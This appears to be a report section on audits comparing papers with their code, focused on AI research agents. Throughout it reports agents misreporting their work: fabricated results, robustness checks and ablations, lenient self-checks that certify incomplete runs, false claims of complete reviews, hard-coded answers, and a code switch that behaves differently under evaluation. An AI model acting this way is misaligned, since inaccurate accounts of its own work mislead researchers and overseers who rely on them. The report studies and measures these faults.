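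Even so, a median of 42% to 50% leaves many failures that cost doesn't explain. 机器之心 lists code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken software dependencies and results that disagreed with the paper. In what looks like a clear mismatch, one paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. The released model could conceivably be a different version from the one tested, in which case the description is accurate and the release is wrong. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the repository contained neither that model nor any script that could produce the table, so readers can't tell from the repository whether the table's description is true.

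*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another Chinese report on SAI's review, gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. It therefore describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. This goes too far, because one of those 58 could have up to 40% of its claims confirmed and some of the rest untested. The report does warn that failure to reproduce a result is very different from fraud.

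### Economics journals

Leading economics journals have for years required authors to supply a replication package with the data and code behind an article. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used these packages to run a far larger audit. They collected 4,452 packages from five top journals and had a language model rerun the calculations and compare the results with the published ones. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

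Missing packages can't explain this rate, because the audit covers only articles with a package. But the rate doesn't measure how often methods descriptions differ from the code, because the workflow checks for numbers that differ from the published ones. A wrong number can come from a typing error in a table as well as from code changed after drafting, and a false description of the method might not change any number.

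A per-article rate also makes errors look more common than they are. Suppose an article and its appendix contain 200 checkable numbers, and each has an independent 0.75% chance of disagreeing with the code. The chance that all 200 agree is 0.9925²⁰⁰, or about 22%, so 78% of such articles would contain at least one discrepancy even though more than 99% of their numbers matched the code. The real articles surely differ from this example, but a similarly low error rate per number could produce the headline figure. Schwartz and colleagues are still working on the audit, and have checked the articles more completely than the appendices.

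The workflow also checked for fragile results. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such fragility is a serious concern about the conclusions, but it can occur even when an article describes its method perfectly.

### Why a failed check may have nothing to do with the text

The audits so far differ in what they compared and what they counted.

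| Papers | What the auditors compared | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 papers, 1984–2017 | Published claims and a new program written from the text | Papers with most claims confirmed | 63.5% |
| 87 NeurIPS 2025 papers with code | Claims in the text and the authors' code | Discrepancies of all kinds | Median of 7 per paper |
| 2,226 ICML 2026 papers | Published claims and reruns or new programs | Papers with a falsified or contested claim | 23% |
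| ICML 2026 oral papers | Published claims and reruns | Reproductions confirming over 80% of claims | 8 of 105 |
| 4,452 economics articles | Published numbers and reruns | Articles with any discrepancy | 78% |

Averaging these results would be meaningless, because even two counts of errors per paper can measure different things. 程 describes a system built on GPT-5 that found an average of 4.7 objective errors per published AI paper it examined, and at least one error in 99.2% of the papers. That average isn't directly comparable to AuditOwl's median of seven, because 54% of the errors were in mathematics and formulas, such as wrong equations and gaps in proofs, and a wrong equation need not conflict with any code.

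A smaller audit provides the best evidence on why checks fail. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the conference STAI-X 2026 but not yet published. Authors first completed a checklist for each result, giving the command to run, the expected output and running time, and any part that outsiders could not reproduce. An agent then had 30 minutes to check each result and record whether the code produced output, what had gone wrong and whether the output matched the paper. A second agent separately decided whether the authors needed to act, and human reviewers approved each request to them.

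The code failed to produce output for 85 of the 133 results, but 68 of those failures required nothing from the authors. Often the experiment took too long to run, or the authors had already said that they could share only part of the data. Of the 48 results where the code ran, three still needed a correction or explanation because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. From the same audit, Dong and colleagues could therefore have reported either that 64% of the results failed or that 15% needed attention.

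Even the 15%, or 20 results, consists mostly of incomplete releases. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. Only three were labeled as problems in the code itself, the label that seems most likely to cover a mismatch between paper and code. All ten author teams that received a request updated their code, and two also revised their manuscript. Reviewers eventually closed all 20 cases, although they accepted some without a full reproduction.

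Long run times and missing files can affect the same result. One checklist gave an estimate of six to ten hours for the first stage of an experiment and named a separate script for the final analysis. The agents reasonably skipped the first stage. When they tried the analysis, they found the script missing and asked the authors for it. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded one failure without showing that only the missing script was the authors' fault.

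Auditors make mistakes too. In one STAI-X paper, the agent reported missing code, but a human reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the repository and withdrew the finding. Dong and colleagues also audited the ten papers with open cases three more times, using the same 39 results and instructions. The agent asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 results. When they gave it blank checklists instead, the counts rose to 28, 29 and 27. So an audit's failure rate depends partly on how much the authors have told the auditor, even when the papers and code stay the same.

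Audit errors can also make a paper look better than it is. Dong and colleagues mention a test with social-science papers in which agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper when they couldn't compute their own because materials were missing. An audit that accepted those numbers would wrongly count the results as reproduced.

A rerun that reproduces the published results can also miss a mismatch between the paper and the code. In one of the repeated STAI-X audits, the authors' checklist told agents to assemble a table from saved results. All three agents with the checklist did this without rerunning the experiments. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the datasets and recalculated the table, which matched the published one. It then read the code that had generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper.

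## How AI agents come to describe procedures they did not run

A person writing up an experiment can draw on memory as well as files, but a research agent has only its context, the text that its language model can read at one time. Most systems divide a study into stages and pass files from one to the next. If a file leaves something out, the next stage cannot recall it. The stage that writes the paper can still produce a convincing methods section, because its model has learned from many papers what such sections usually contain.

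In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks based on published work to eight agents, each a different combination of a language model and the software that runs it, and kept the files from all 800 attempts. A judging agent then compared each report with the code, data and logs behind it. It found that the code departed from the claimed method in 72.1% of attempts, and that the report made claims the code and logs could not support in 60.5%. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents write up the work they meant to do rather than the work they did, and that the evidence against a report is usually in the agent's own files.

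The 72.1% may include cases where the agent changed its plan and said so, which would not be mismatches between the report and the code. One definition in the study counts any difference between the code and the agent's proposal as a deviation, while another compares the code with the report's method section. The judge also makes mistakes, with a precision of about 85% and a recall of about 81% on 50 attempts that experts had labelled. These figures cover all 45 kinds of failure together, so the accuracy for this kind could be higher or lower.

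### From the plan to the code

Agents often write a simpler method than they planned and keep the original name for it. In one case described by Fei and colleagues, an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash studied gravitational waves from orbiting bodies. In its report, the agent claimed to use second-order self-force theory, a demanding calculation of how a body's own gravity alters its orbit, and cited published numerical results. The code never loaded those results. It used a polynomial with coefficients the agent had hard-coded, and those coefficients produced the reported effect. The agent still concluded that a planned space-based detector would need the second-order theory.

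Agents also make substitutions when someone else has set the target. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four agents to reproduce one specified result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The main failure was running the wrong experiment in 46 of the 400 attempts, and measuring the wrong model or other released file in another 38. The agents were not always to blame, because for seven of the papers the authors' own model description or configuration file contradicted a setting in the paper.

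A substitute can be acceptable if the agent shows that it does the same job. One of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had trouble installing software packages on the study's computers. For one paper, it rebuilt the package from source. When the authors' scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. For another paper, it replaced the missing package with a version it had not validated, and the auditor disqualified the result. If both reports had named only the authors' software, a reader could not have told the two cases apart.

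Agents also reduce the planned work. Lee and colleagues read the trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps, for a random sample of 64 submissions to their benchmark. In 21 of them, the agent ran fewer experiments, made an easier comparison or pursued a narrower objective than required, without permission. Human researchers deviate from their plans in the same way, often for good reasons.

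### From the code to the run

A program can contain a procedure that no experiment used. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) presents a research agent that starts from a published paper and its code, modifies the method until it beats the original, and writes up the result. Miyai and colleagues compared three of the agent's papers with the code and results. One methods section describes a step that was optional in the code and never switched on in the experiments. They attribute the error to the many rounds of changes, which had made the code complicated. Only the configuration or the logs would show that the step was off.

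Fei and colleagues found a stranger example in a task on quantum error correction. The agent had to search for the variant of an error-correcting code that gave the fewest errors. Its program returned a stored answer unless the user turned on a setting that ran the search, and that setting was never on during grading. The search code was real and had probably produced the stored answer in an earlier session. Comments in the program explained this arrangement. A paper that described the search would probably be accurate about the agent's earlier work, but not about how the graded program got its answer.

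Sometimes the agent plans an experiment and never starts it. In a case that Lee and colleagues traced, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two values of a setting called n_k, 6 and 7. When the agent wrote its launcher, the script that starts the runs, it listed these families only at 7, so the four experiments at n_k = 6 never ran. It then wrote a checker to confirm that everything had finished, but gave it the launcher's list instead of the plan. All 41 entries on that list had results, so the checker reported "41/41" and no missing outputs.

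The checker could not report the four experiments at n_k = 6 as missing, because they were not on the list. If everything else on the list matched the plan, the correct figure was 41 of 45. The checker established that every scheduled run had finished, but the agent took this to mean that every planned run had finished, and it kept trusting the checker in later reviews. Rerunning the checker with the same list would have given the same result. Using a list taken from the plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

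Lee and colleagues call this lenient self-verification, meaning that an agent treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement, or accepts a result despite evidence against it. They saw it in 58 of the 64 trajectories. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar habit outside research. It cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of all runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

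In 34 of the 64 trajectories, the agent recognised an unmet requirement but documented it or worked around it instead of fixing it. This can be honest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed a target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test transfer, and it made those results the focus of its paper. The counts therefore measure habits that can lead to mismatches, and some of the papers counted may describe their experiments correctly.

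### From the runs to the summary

An agent may have run dozens of versions of a program by the time it writes its paper. AI Scientist-v2, a research agent from Sakana AI, develops its versions in four stages. The last stage runs ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to see how much that part matters. The writing stage receives summaries of all four stages.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited AI Scientist-v2 and four other research agents. Each agent wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions, for 75 papers in total. All five agents used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between models cannot explain differences in the results.

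On one problem, distributing language models across processors, an AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the code submitted with it scored 22.79, where higher scores are better. The reported score came from an ablation of the method's starting step, so it belonged to a different program. Meng and colleagues found four such mismatches among the 12 AI Scientist-v2 papers whose scores they could check. They describe the writer as picking the most favourable score available. However, one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% worse than its code achieved, which looks more like a mix-up.

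The audit itself caused some of the confusion. AI Scientist-v2 is designed to train machine-learning models, so Meng and colleagues had to adapt it to their problems. In the original system, a language model chooses the best version and the writer works from it. The auditors instead treated the highest-scoring version as the submitted code. The two versions were different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the auditors did not have the papers rewritten. In one of their descriptions, the selection covers only the first two stages, and in another it covers all four. If it had covered all four, the version that scored 25.39 should have been selected, so the exact cause of that gap remains uncertain.

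### From the summary to the text

Meng and colleagues compared methods with code by having a language model read each method section alongside the submitted program several times and taking the majority verdict. They instructed the model to accept simplifications and fail a paper only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm.

| System | How it works | Papers that match their code | Example of a mismatch |
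|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 23 stages in a fixed order, with a writer that does not see the program's logic | 3 of 15 | Paper: 36 ways of prompting a language model. Code: fixed rules for reordering a table |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Search in four stages, then a separate writer | 5 of 15 | Not comparable, because the auditors replaced the code |
| DeepScientist | One agent with separate coding and writing skills | 5 of 15 | Paper: evolutionary search led by a language model. Code: a fixed load-balancing procedure |
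| AI-Researcher | Separate agents for the literature, coding and writing | 12 of 15 | Paper: iterated local search. Code: simulated annealing, another search method |
| ScientistOne | A writer that works from tagged evidence, then a check of every claim | 14 of 15 | Paper: search guided by a language model. Code: a fixed routing procedure |

Meng and colleagues advise excluding AI Scientist-v2 from this comparison. Besides the replaced code, its files contained tuning and record-keeping code that the judge counted against the method section. Its five passes are also odd, because the submitted program used a different algorithm from the writer's in every run. Either some of the paired versions were similar, or the judge was lenient.

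AutoResearchClaw had the lowest score, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the way it divides the work. It writes the code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper from stage 16 onwards. The writer receives information about the experiments but not the program's logic, so it makes up a name and a mechanism. One of its papers describes a scheduling method called STAR that encodes conflicts between transactions as bits, estimates costs with a quick approximation and spaces the most contested transactions evenly. The code does none of this. It keeps conflicts in ordinary Python sets and runs the full simulator at every step. The paper's reported score of 3,311 was still within about 3% of the average on reruns, so someone checking only the numbers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

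An appendix to the audit gives another cause. AutoResearchClaw tends to split a program into several files, but the tasks accepted only one file, and five of the 15 submitted programs depended on files that were missing. The judge may have called a step absent when it was in one of those files. Even if all five were false alarms, seven of the 15 papers would still describe the wrong algorithm.

Whether a methods description matches the code probably depends more on what the writing agent reads, and whether anything makes it consult the code, than on how many agents share the work. AI-Researcher also has a separate writing agent, yet 12 of its papers match their code, so a separate writer alone is not enough to produce mismatches. DeepScientist uses a single agent for coding and writing, and only five of its papers match, even though its reported scores held up in 11 of the 12 papers where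 the auditors could check them.

The mismatches are mostly large. Meng and colleagues counted 95 separate mismatches in 25 papers, excluding AI Scientist-v2. In 49 of these mismatches, a component described in the text was missing from the code, incomplete or replaced by a trivial fallback. SciCoQA would class most of these as code omissions. In another 37, the code used a different class of algorithm from the one described, which SciCoQA would class as a difference. The other nine involved undisclosed code that the auditors considered misleading.

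ScientistOne's score warrants particular caution because Meng and colleagues built the system, adapted its competitors to the tasks, and audited for the same kinds of fault that ScientistOne tries to remove from its drafts. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged papers it had written, and people checked only a sample of its verdicts on methods. The two-paper gap between ScientistOne and AI-Researcher could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 11-paper gap between ScientistOne and AutoResearchClaw, but that gap may partly reflect how well each system suited the tasks.

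The one paper that ScientistOne got wrong suggests a further cause of error. It describes a search guided by a language model, but the program never calls a language model. ScientistOne itself uses a language model to search for programs, so the writer may have confused the algorithm with the process that found it. DeepScientist's "LLM-driven evolutionary search over 27 generations" could have the same explanation.

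Letting the writer read the code helps, at least with the main method. Miyai and colleagues' system writes the method section first and bases it on the final code. They found the resulting descriptions generally accurate, apart from some ambiguities and the unused option. But at least two of the three papers also described auxiliary experiments that nobody had run, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. Such experiments usually support an ablation or analysis, where readers pay less attention than to the main results. These three papers were the best of 18, selected by an author who knew the original work well, so the others may be worse.

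Revision can add fabrications to a paper. Miyai and colleagues had AI reviewers comment on each draft and told the writer to respond. When a reviewer asked for more thorough ablations, the writer often made some up, and the review score rose. The reviewers saw only the paper, so they could not have known the ablations were made up. A system that kept the highest-scoring draft would therefore tend to keep a fabricated one. Among the drafts extending one of the original papers, some scored higher than the one the researchers chose and contained more false numbers and claims.

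Fei and colleagues describe an agent that invented a procedure without a reviewer prompting it. The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared how two historical texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, treated heredity and environment. Its report included a robustness check, a second analysis meant to show that the first was sound. The agent claimed to have catalogued 30 environmental annotations in one text and 14 hereditarian assertions in the other. The code contained no such catalogue. It listed 10 features for one side and 11 for the other, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the agent had assigned. The report also claimed that the agent had coded both texts in full, although the downloads had been cut short.

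An LLM judge gave the report full marks on every dimension without comparing it with the code. The invented robustness check may even have raised its score, since a good report on this subject would contain one. The judging agent that read the files found the problem because it could search them for the numbers 30 and 14 and for any program that might have produced them.

### Drift, carelessness and deception

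A description that doesn't match the code is a mismatch whatever the cause, but the cause affects how far to trust the rest of the agent's work. With drift, the description was true of a plan or an earlier version, and the work then changed. With carelessness, the agent had the files but did not check the text against them. With deception, the agent had evidence that a statement was false and presented it as true anyway to gain something, such as a better grade. People disagree about what a language model can be said to know, but the records should look different under each explanation.

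If a description is wrong because of drift, an earlier document should match it. The AI Scientist-v2 papers may well pass this test, because the version each writer worked from did exist before the auditors submitted another. The robustness check on the historical texts does not seem to pass. The word "robustness" appears only four times in the agent's log, each time while the agent was drafting the report, so there is no sign of an abandoned plan. Carelessness is a poor explanation too, because it leads to mistakes about things that exist, such as miscounting a real catalogue. The agent fabricated the check, but it is harder to say whether this was also deception, since the model may simply have filled in what such a report normally includes.

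What the agent could read when it wrote also matters. AutoResearchClaw's writer could not conceal a program it had never seen, though it did present guesses as facts. In another of Fei and colleagues' cases, the agent knew about the problem. It reported that a simple model for predicting the energy demand of buildings had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review of the report, it noted that the neural network had almost certainly failed to train and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the finding in the abstract. Agents recognised a serious flaw and delivered the report without fixing it in 82.5% of the 800 attempts. Because the admission appears in the same report, this looks more like negligence than concealment, but somebody who reads only the abstract will still be misled.

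Careless errors should sometimes make the work look worse, while deceptive ones should nearly always make it look better. Salunkhe and colleagues asked their agents whether each reproduction had succeeded and compared the answers with an audit. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, which a general tendency to exaggerate would not produce.

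Meng and colleagues found nine papers whose scores differed from the rerun by less than 5%, and the errors consistently favoured a better headline number. This pattern does not prove intent, because an agent that runs a program whose results vary slightly between runs and reports the best score will produce it even without meaning to mislead anyone.

Experiments can show more than records because they can change what the agent has to work with. To reduce invented results, Miyai and colleagues tried explicitly ordering the agent not to invent data and giving it a structured summary of the real experiments, with a detailed description of each setting and its outcome. The summary proved particularly important, and without enough correct information the agent kept inventing results despite the order. This suggests that many of the inventions filled gaps in the agent's information. Such gaps do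 not explain all of them, since some remained even with the summary and a reviewer's request could also prompt them.

Differences between models also suggest more than one mechanism. Fei and colleagues found that claims without support in the files were about equally common in all eight systems, but invented results were much more common in some than in others. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 by Claude Sonnet 5, and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Stronger models seem to invent less without becoming much better at checking their reports against their files.

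Even suspicious-looking code is weak evidence of intent. Meng and colleagues labelled nine of their 95 findings deceptive, all in AutoResearchClaw papers. Four involved hidden switches that selected one of several algorithms, though the paper described only one. The switches had names such as "CONDITION" and "ABLATION", and programmers commonly use switches like these to run several versions of an experiment from one file. The other five findings are harder to excuse. In one paper, the program was supposed to return an order for a table's columns, but it returned an empty list and rearranged the values internally to raise its score.

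In two papers, AI Scientist-v2 produced code that looks worse still, as if it could detect a test. The program tuned its settings during development but skipped the tuning when the auditors evaluated it. The agent probably copied the switch, a variable called "_ADRS_EVAL_GUARD", from its starting code, to which the auditors had added a guarded evaluation routine. The switch also lowered the program's score, from 26.26 to 22.34 in one of the papers, so it would not have helped the agent cheat.

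The agent's notes from when it wrote the false sentence, and its response when questioned, would be better evidence of deception. An investigator could ask which run produced the robustness check and give the agent access to its files. An agent that had drifted or been careless should find the gap and correct the text. Inventing a file to support the claim would be much harder to excuse as a mistake.

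## Whether AI agents make mismatches more or less common

Research agents and people both often misdescribe their experiments, but no study published by early December 2026 appears to compare papers written with and without AI using the same auditor and the same definition of a mismatch. No trial appears to have randomly assigned AI assistance to researchers and then checked their papers against their code. The existing studies either measure agents alone or compare agents and people on something much simpler than a paper.

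### What a fair comparison would need

The most informative design would be a randomised trial in which researchers start from similar study plans and are assigned to work with a coding assistant, a research agent or no AI. If researchers chose for themselves, differences between people and projects could explain the result. For example, someone with little programming experience may rely on an agent more and also be less able to check its code.

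In a fair comparison, every group would give the same materials, including run logs, to an auditor who didn't know which papers involved AI. Suppose two papers each contain ten mismatches, and the auditor finds 50% of them from the code alone but 80% from the code and run logs together. If only the paper co-written with an agent had run logs, the auditor would report eight mismatches in that paper and five in the other, although the two were equally inaccurate.

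An automated auditor would miss many mismatches even with equal materials, since the best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested missed more than half. The comparison would still be valid if the auditor missed the same share in each group. But a language model might be better at following code written by a similar model, so researchers would have to test for this by planting known errors in both kinds of paper.

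Authors should also be able to reply to the findings. Dong and colleagues describe one project, Artisan, in which authors confirmed discrepancies and repaired errors in their code, but auditors elsewhere have had to withdraw a false accusation. Replies could be harder to get for the AI group, because a person who directed an agent may not know the code well enough to judge a finding.

The trial would also have to be large. If half of the papers written without AI contained a serious mismatch and AI raised the share to 60%, researchers would need roughly 390 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 70% would take a little over 90 per group.

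Comparing existing papers would take less work, but papers written without AI are becoming hard to find. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* describes running Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, on several sets of papers. In samples of 996 submissions to the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share with a score of at least 50% rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. At another conference, FAccT, the share was 1.0% in 2025, so the problem varies by community. Pangram examines only the text, so a paper with a low score may still depend on code that an agent wrote.

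### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, is the largest recent test of research agents. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up must meet, and the agents saw all of them in advance.

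Nine agents attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. The agents had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. Because agents in early experiments often stopped before finishing the work, Lee and colleagues relaunched each one for up to five rounds so that it could review its submission and continue.

GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper, along with its code and logs, four times by answering a fixed list of questions. An item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. One list, the integrity rubric, covers faults that would make a paper untrustworthy regardless of its results. A paper fails if it fails any item on this list.

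None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reason was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers, two-thirds of the total. Each agent's figures below are out of 15, and one paper can count in several columns.

| Agent | Failed integrity check | Paper and code conflict | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work |
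|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All agents | 114 | 90 | 85 | 68 |

The number of mismatched papers ranges from 0 to 15 across AI agents, so a single mismatch rate for all of them makes little sense. Some of the difference looks like real progress. Anthropic's Opus models went from 15 mismatched papers to 12 and then 5 over three releases, all with the same agent software. The judge came from a rival company, so a preference for its own writing can't explain the improvement.

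GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers, so bias toward its own work could help explain its perfect score. Even without that bias, whatever led the model to misdescribe a program may also lead it to accept the description. Lee and colleagues compared Astra's verdicts with those of human experts, and they agreed on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. But the experts read papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not Astra, and answered questions about scientific quality, not whether the text matched the code. Lee and colleagues also used a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but report only how consistent its gradings were.

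There are two other reasons to be cautious about the zero. Four of Astra's papers failed the integrity check, but the published failure categories explain at most two, so the others could conceivably involve the code. The sample is also small. An agent that produced a mismatch in one paper out of ten would still write 15 papers without one about a fifth of the time.

The count of 90 may be too high for another reason. Lee and colleagues at one point describe these failures as mismatches between the paper, its code and its protocol, so some may be deviations from the assigned protocol that the paper reported accurately.

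Lee and colleagues compared the same agent's attempts at different problems and found no meaningful relation between how long it ran and the share of integrity items it passed.

### Counts and pass rates

No people wrote papers for this benchmark, and the audit of NeurIPS 2025 papers by Iversen and colleagues can't reliably fill that gap. Their system, AuditOwl, reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper, while the benchmark's judge gave pass-or-fail grades, so comparing the two could support either answer. If one discrepancy were enough to fail a paper, at least half of the NeurIPS papers would fail by a wide margin, and people might look worse than the agents. If the judge had instead counted every false sentence in the agents' papers, the agents might look far worse, because a failed item counts once no matter how many errors it contains.

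As with the economics articles, the share of papers that fail also depends on how many items the auditors check. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.77% of its integrity items. If each item had that chance of passing independently, about 29% of papers would fail a rubric of 15 items, and about 49% would fail one of 30. The weaker agents' results depend less on the number of items. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items to pass, six of the nine agents still failed on every paper.

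The two audits also looked for different faults. AuditOwl included missing code and technical bugs, while the integrity rubric covers faults specific to each problem. The agents knew that every number had to trace to a log entry, which is more than most conferences require of human authors. Some of the NeurIPS authors had probably used coding assistants, so their papers are a poor sample of work without AI.

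### Other tests of research agents

In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 201 research tasks, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet fabricated results on 8 of 10 selected tasks. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that agents fabricate results about 80% of the time. With only ten tasks, the true rate for that system could plausibly have been from about 50% to 94%, and several generations of newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

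In those eight cases, the results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues traced one of them and found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when explicitly told not to fabricate. This fault is more serious than a typical mismatch, but it is a different problem, because a paper that openly described its data as simulated would match its code and still provide no evidence about the real experiment.

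In the same study, the problems auditors found depended heavily on what they could see. The human reviewers mostly read the papers and caught results that looked implausible, such as a score of 0.65 where random guessing should give about 0.5. The LLM judge could also inspect the code and logs, and it found more cases.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison with people in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics, 39 papers each. Two of the researchers then checked every paper against its code and result files for numbers that didn't match the files, components missing from the code, and settings that differed from the configuration. They found at least one such conflict in 44 papers (38%). The rate was 5% for Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% for Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% for Kimi Code (K2.5).

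The study also includes 200 human submissions to the conference ICLR 2025, but an automated reviewer scored them from the manuscript alone, and nobody inspected their code. Its scores averaged 5.45 out of 10 for Claude Code's papers and 5.42 for the human submissions, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. Nearly a third of the Claude Code papers conflicted with their own files, so a good score for a manuscript is weak evidence that it is accurate. The human papers could have conflicted with their files more or less often.

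When AI reviewers could see the code and logs, the agents' average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to problems that were not visible in the manuscripts. Part of the drop may come from using different reviewers, and papers written by humans might also have lost points.

The agents also wrote different kinds of papers. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers, while 87% of Codex's were empirical studies, often small pilot experiments. A new method usually has more components to misdescribe. Kimi Code also planned an average of 13.2 experiments per paper, versus 5.7 for Codex, but spent less time overall (4.1 hours versus 6.8). Its high mismatch rate may therefore reflect overambitious plans as well as careless writing. A comparison between agents and people would be hard to interpret for the same reason if one group attempted harder projects.

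Rates from separate benchmarks don't form a trend either. Opus 4.6 had conflicts in 31% of its papers here, and its successor, Opus 4.8, had them in all 15 of its papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. Harder problems and a stricter rubric are more likely explanations than the newer model being that much less careful.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 six days and a $3,000 budget to answer each of the research questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both. One reviewer called the methodological choices "bizarre", and neither thought the paper had answered its question.

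The papers nevertheless seem to have been honest. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting data to support a better story. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. They also supplied code for every result in the paper, including a single script to reproduce them all. Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 colleagues who answered the question expected the agents to cherry-pick their results.

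The main agent in each run could delegate work to subagents, and Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five before they reached the final draft.

It is hard to say why the same model did so much better here. The instruction to double-check and the many rounds of AI review may have helped. But Kirgis and colleagues were looking for misleading results, while Lee and colleagues' judge checked specific statements against the code. A misdescribed setting that didn't affect the conclusions could have passed Kirgis and colleagues' check but failed Lee and colleagues'. Two papers are far too few to estimate a rate.

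The papers were accurate but not easy to understand, and a correct methods section does little for a reader who can't follow it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to rewrite their drafts more accessibly, but one reviewer still complained that the hedging obscured "what was actually done and found".

### Coding assistants and pull requests

These agents worked almost alone. Most researchers who use AI direct it more closely, and no trial or survey seems to measure how this affects the accuracy of their methods sections. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software development, where coding agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program with a written description for its maintainers. Like a methods section, the description can describe something that the code doesn't do.

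Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found serious inconsistencies between description and code in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Of the inconsistent descriptions they classified by hand, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes. The first group resembles what this report calls code omissions, and the second resembles paper omissions.

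The 1.7% depends heavily on how they measured inconsistency. Their program scored each request from 0 to 1, giving 40% of the weight to whether the description mentioned the right types of file, 30% to whether its length suited the size of the change, and 30% to whether its wording suited the type of task. Anything below 0.61 counted as inconsistent. The program would flag a description that claimed new tests when no test file had changed if it scored zero on file types, because its total could then be at most 0.6. But a description that gave the wrong formula could get full marks, so the program would probably miss the unreported sigmoid in the FiLM case.

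Gong and colleagues checked the program against 600 requests they had labelled by hand. It had a precision of 74% and a recall of 55%, so it missed nearly half of the clear inconsistencies in that sample. Some of the inconsistencies it found were probably unfinished work rather than false reports. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains changes and to look for stock phrases announcing that the agent is starting work. Maintainers accepted only 28.3% of the inconsistent requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, so many of the false descriptions never entered a project's history.

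Gong and colleagues had no human comparison group, but two other studies of the same collection of pull requests did.

| | What it compared | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Description and code changes, by one language model's measure of meaning (mean) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | The same, by a second model that also follows how data moves through the code (mean) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
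| Pham and Ghaleb | Message for a single change and the code (median) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
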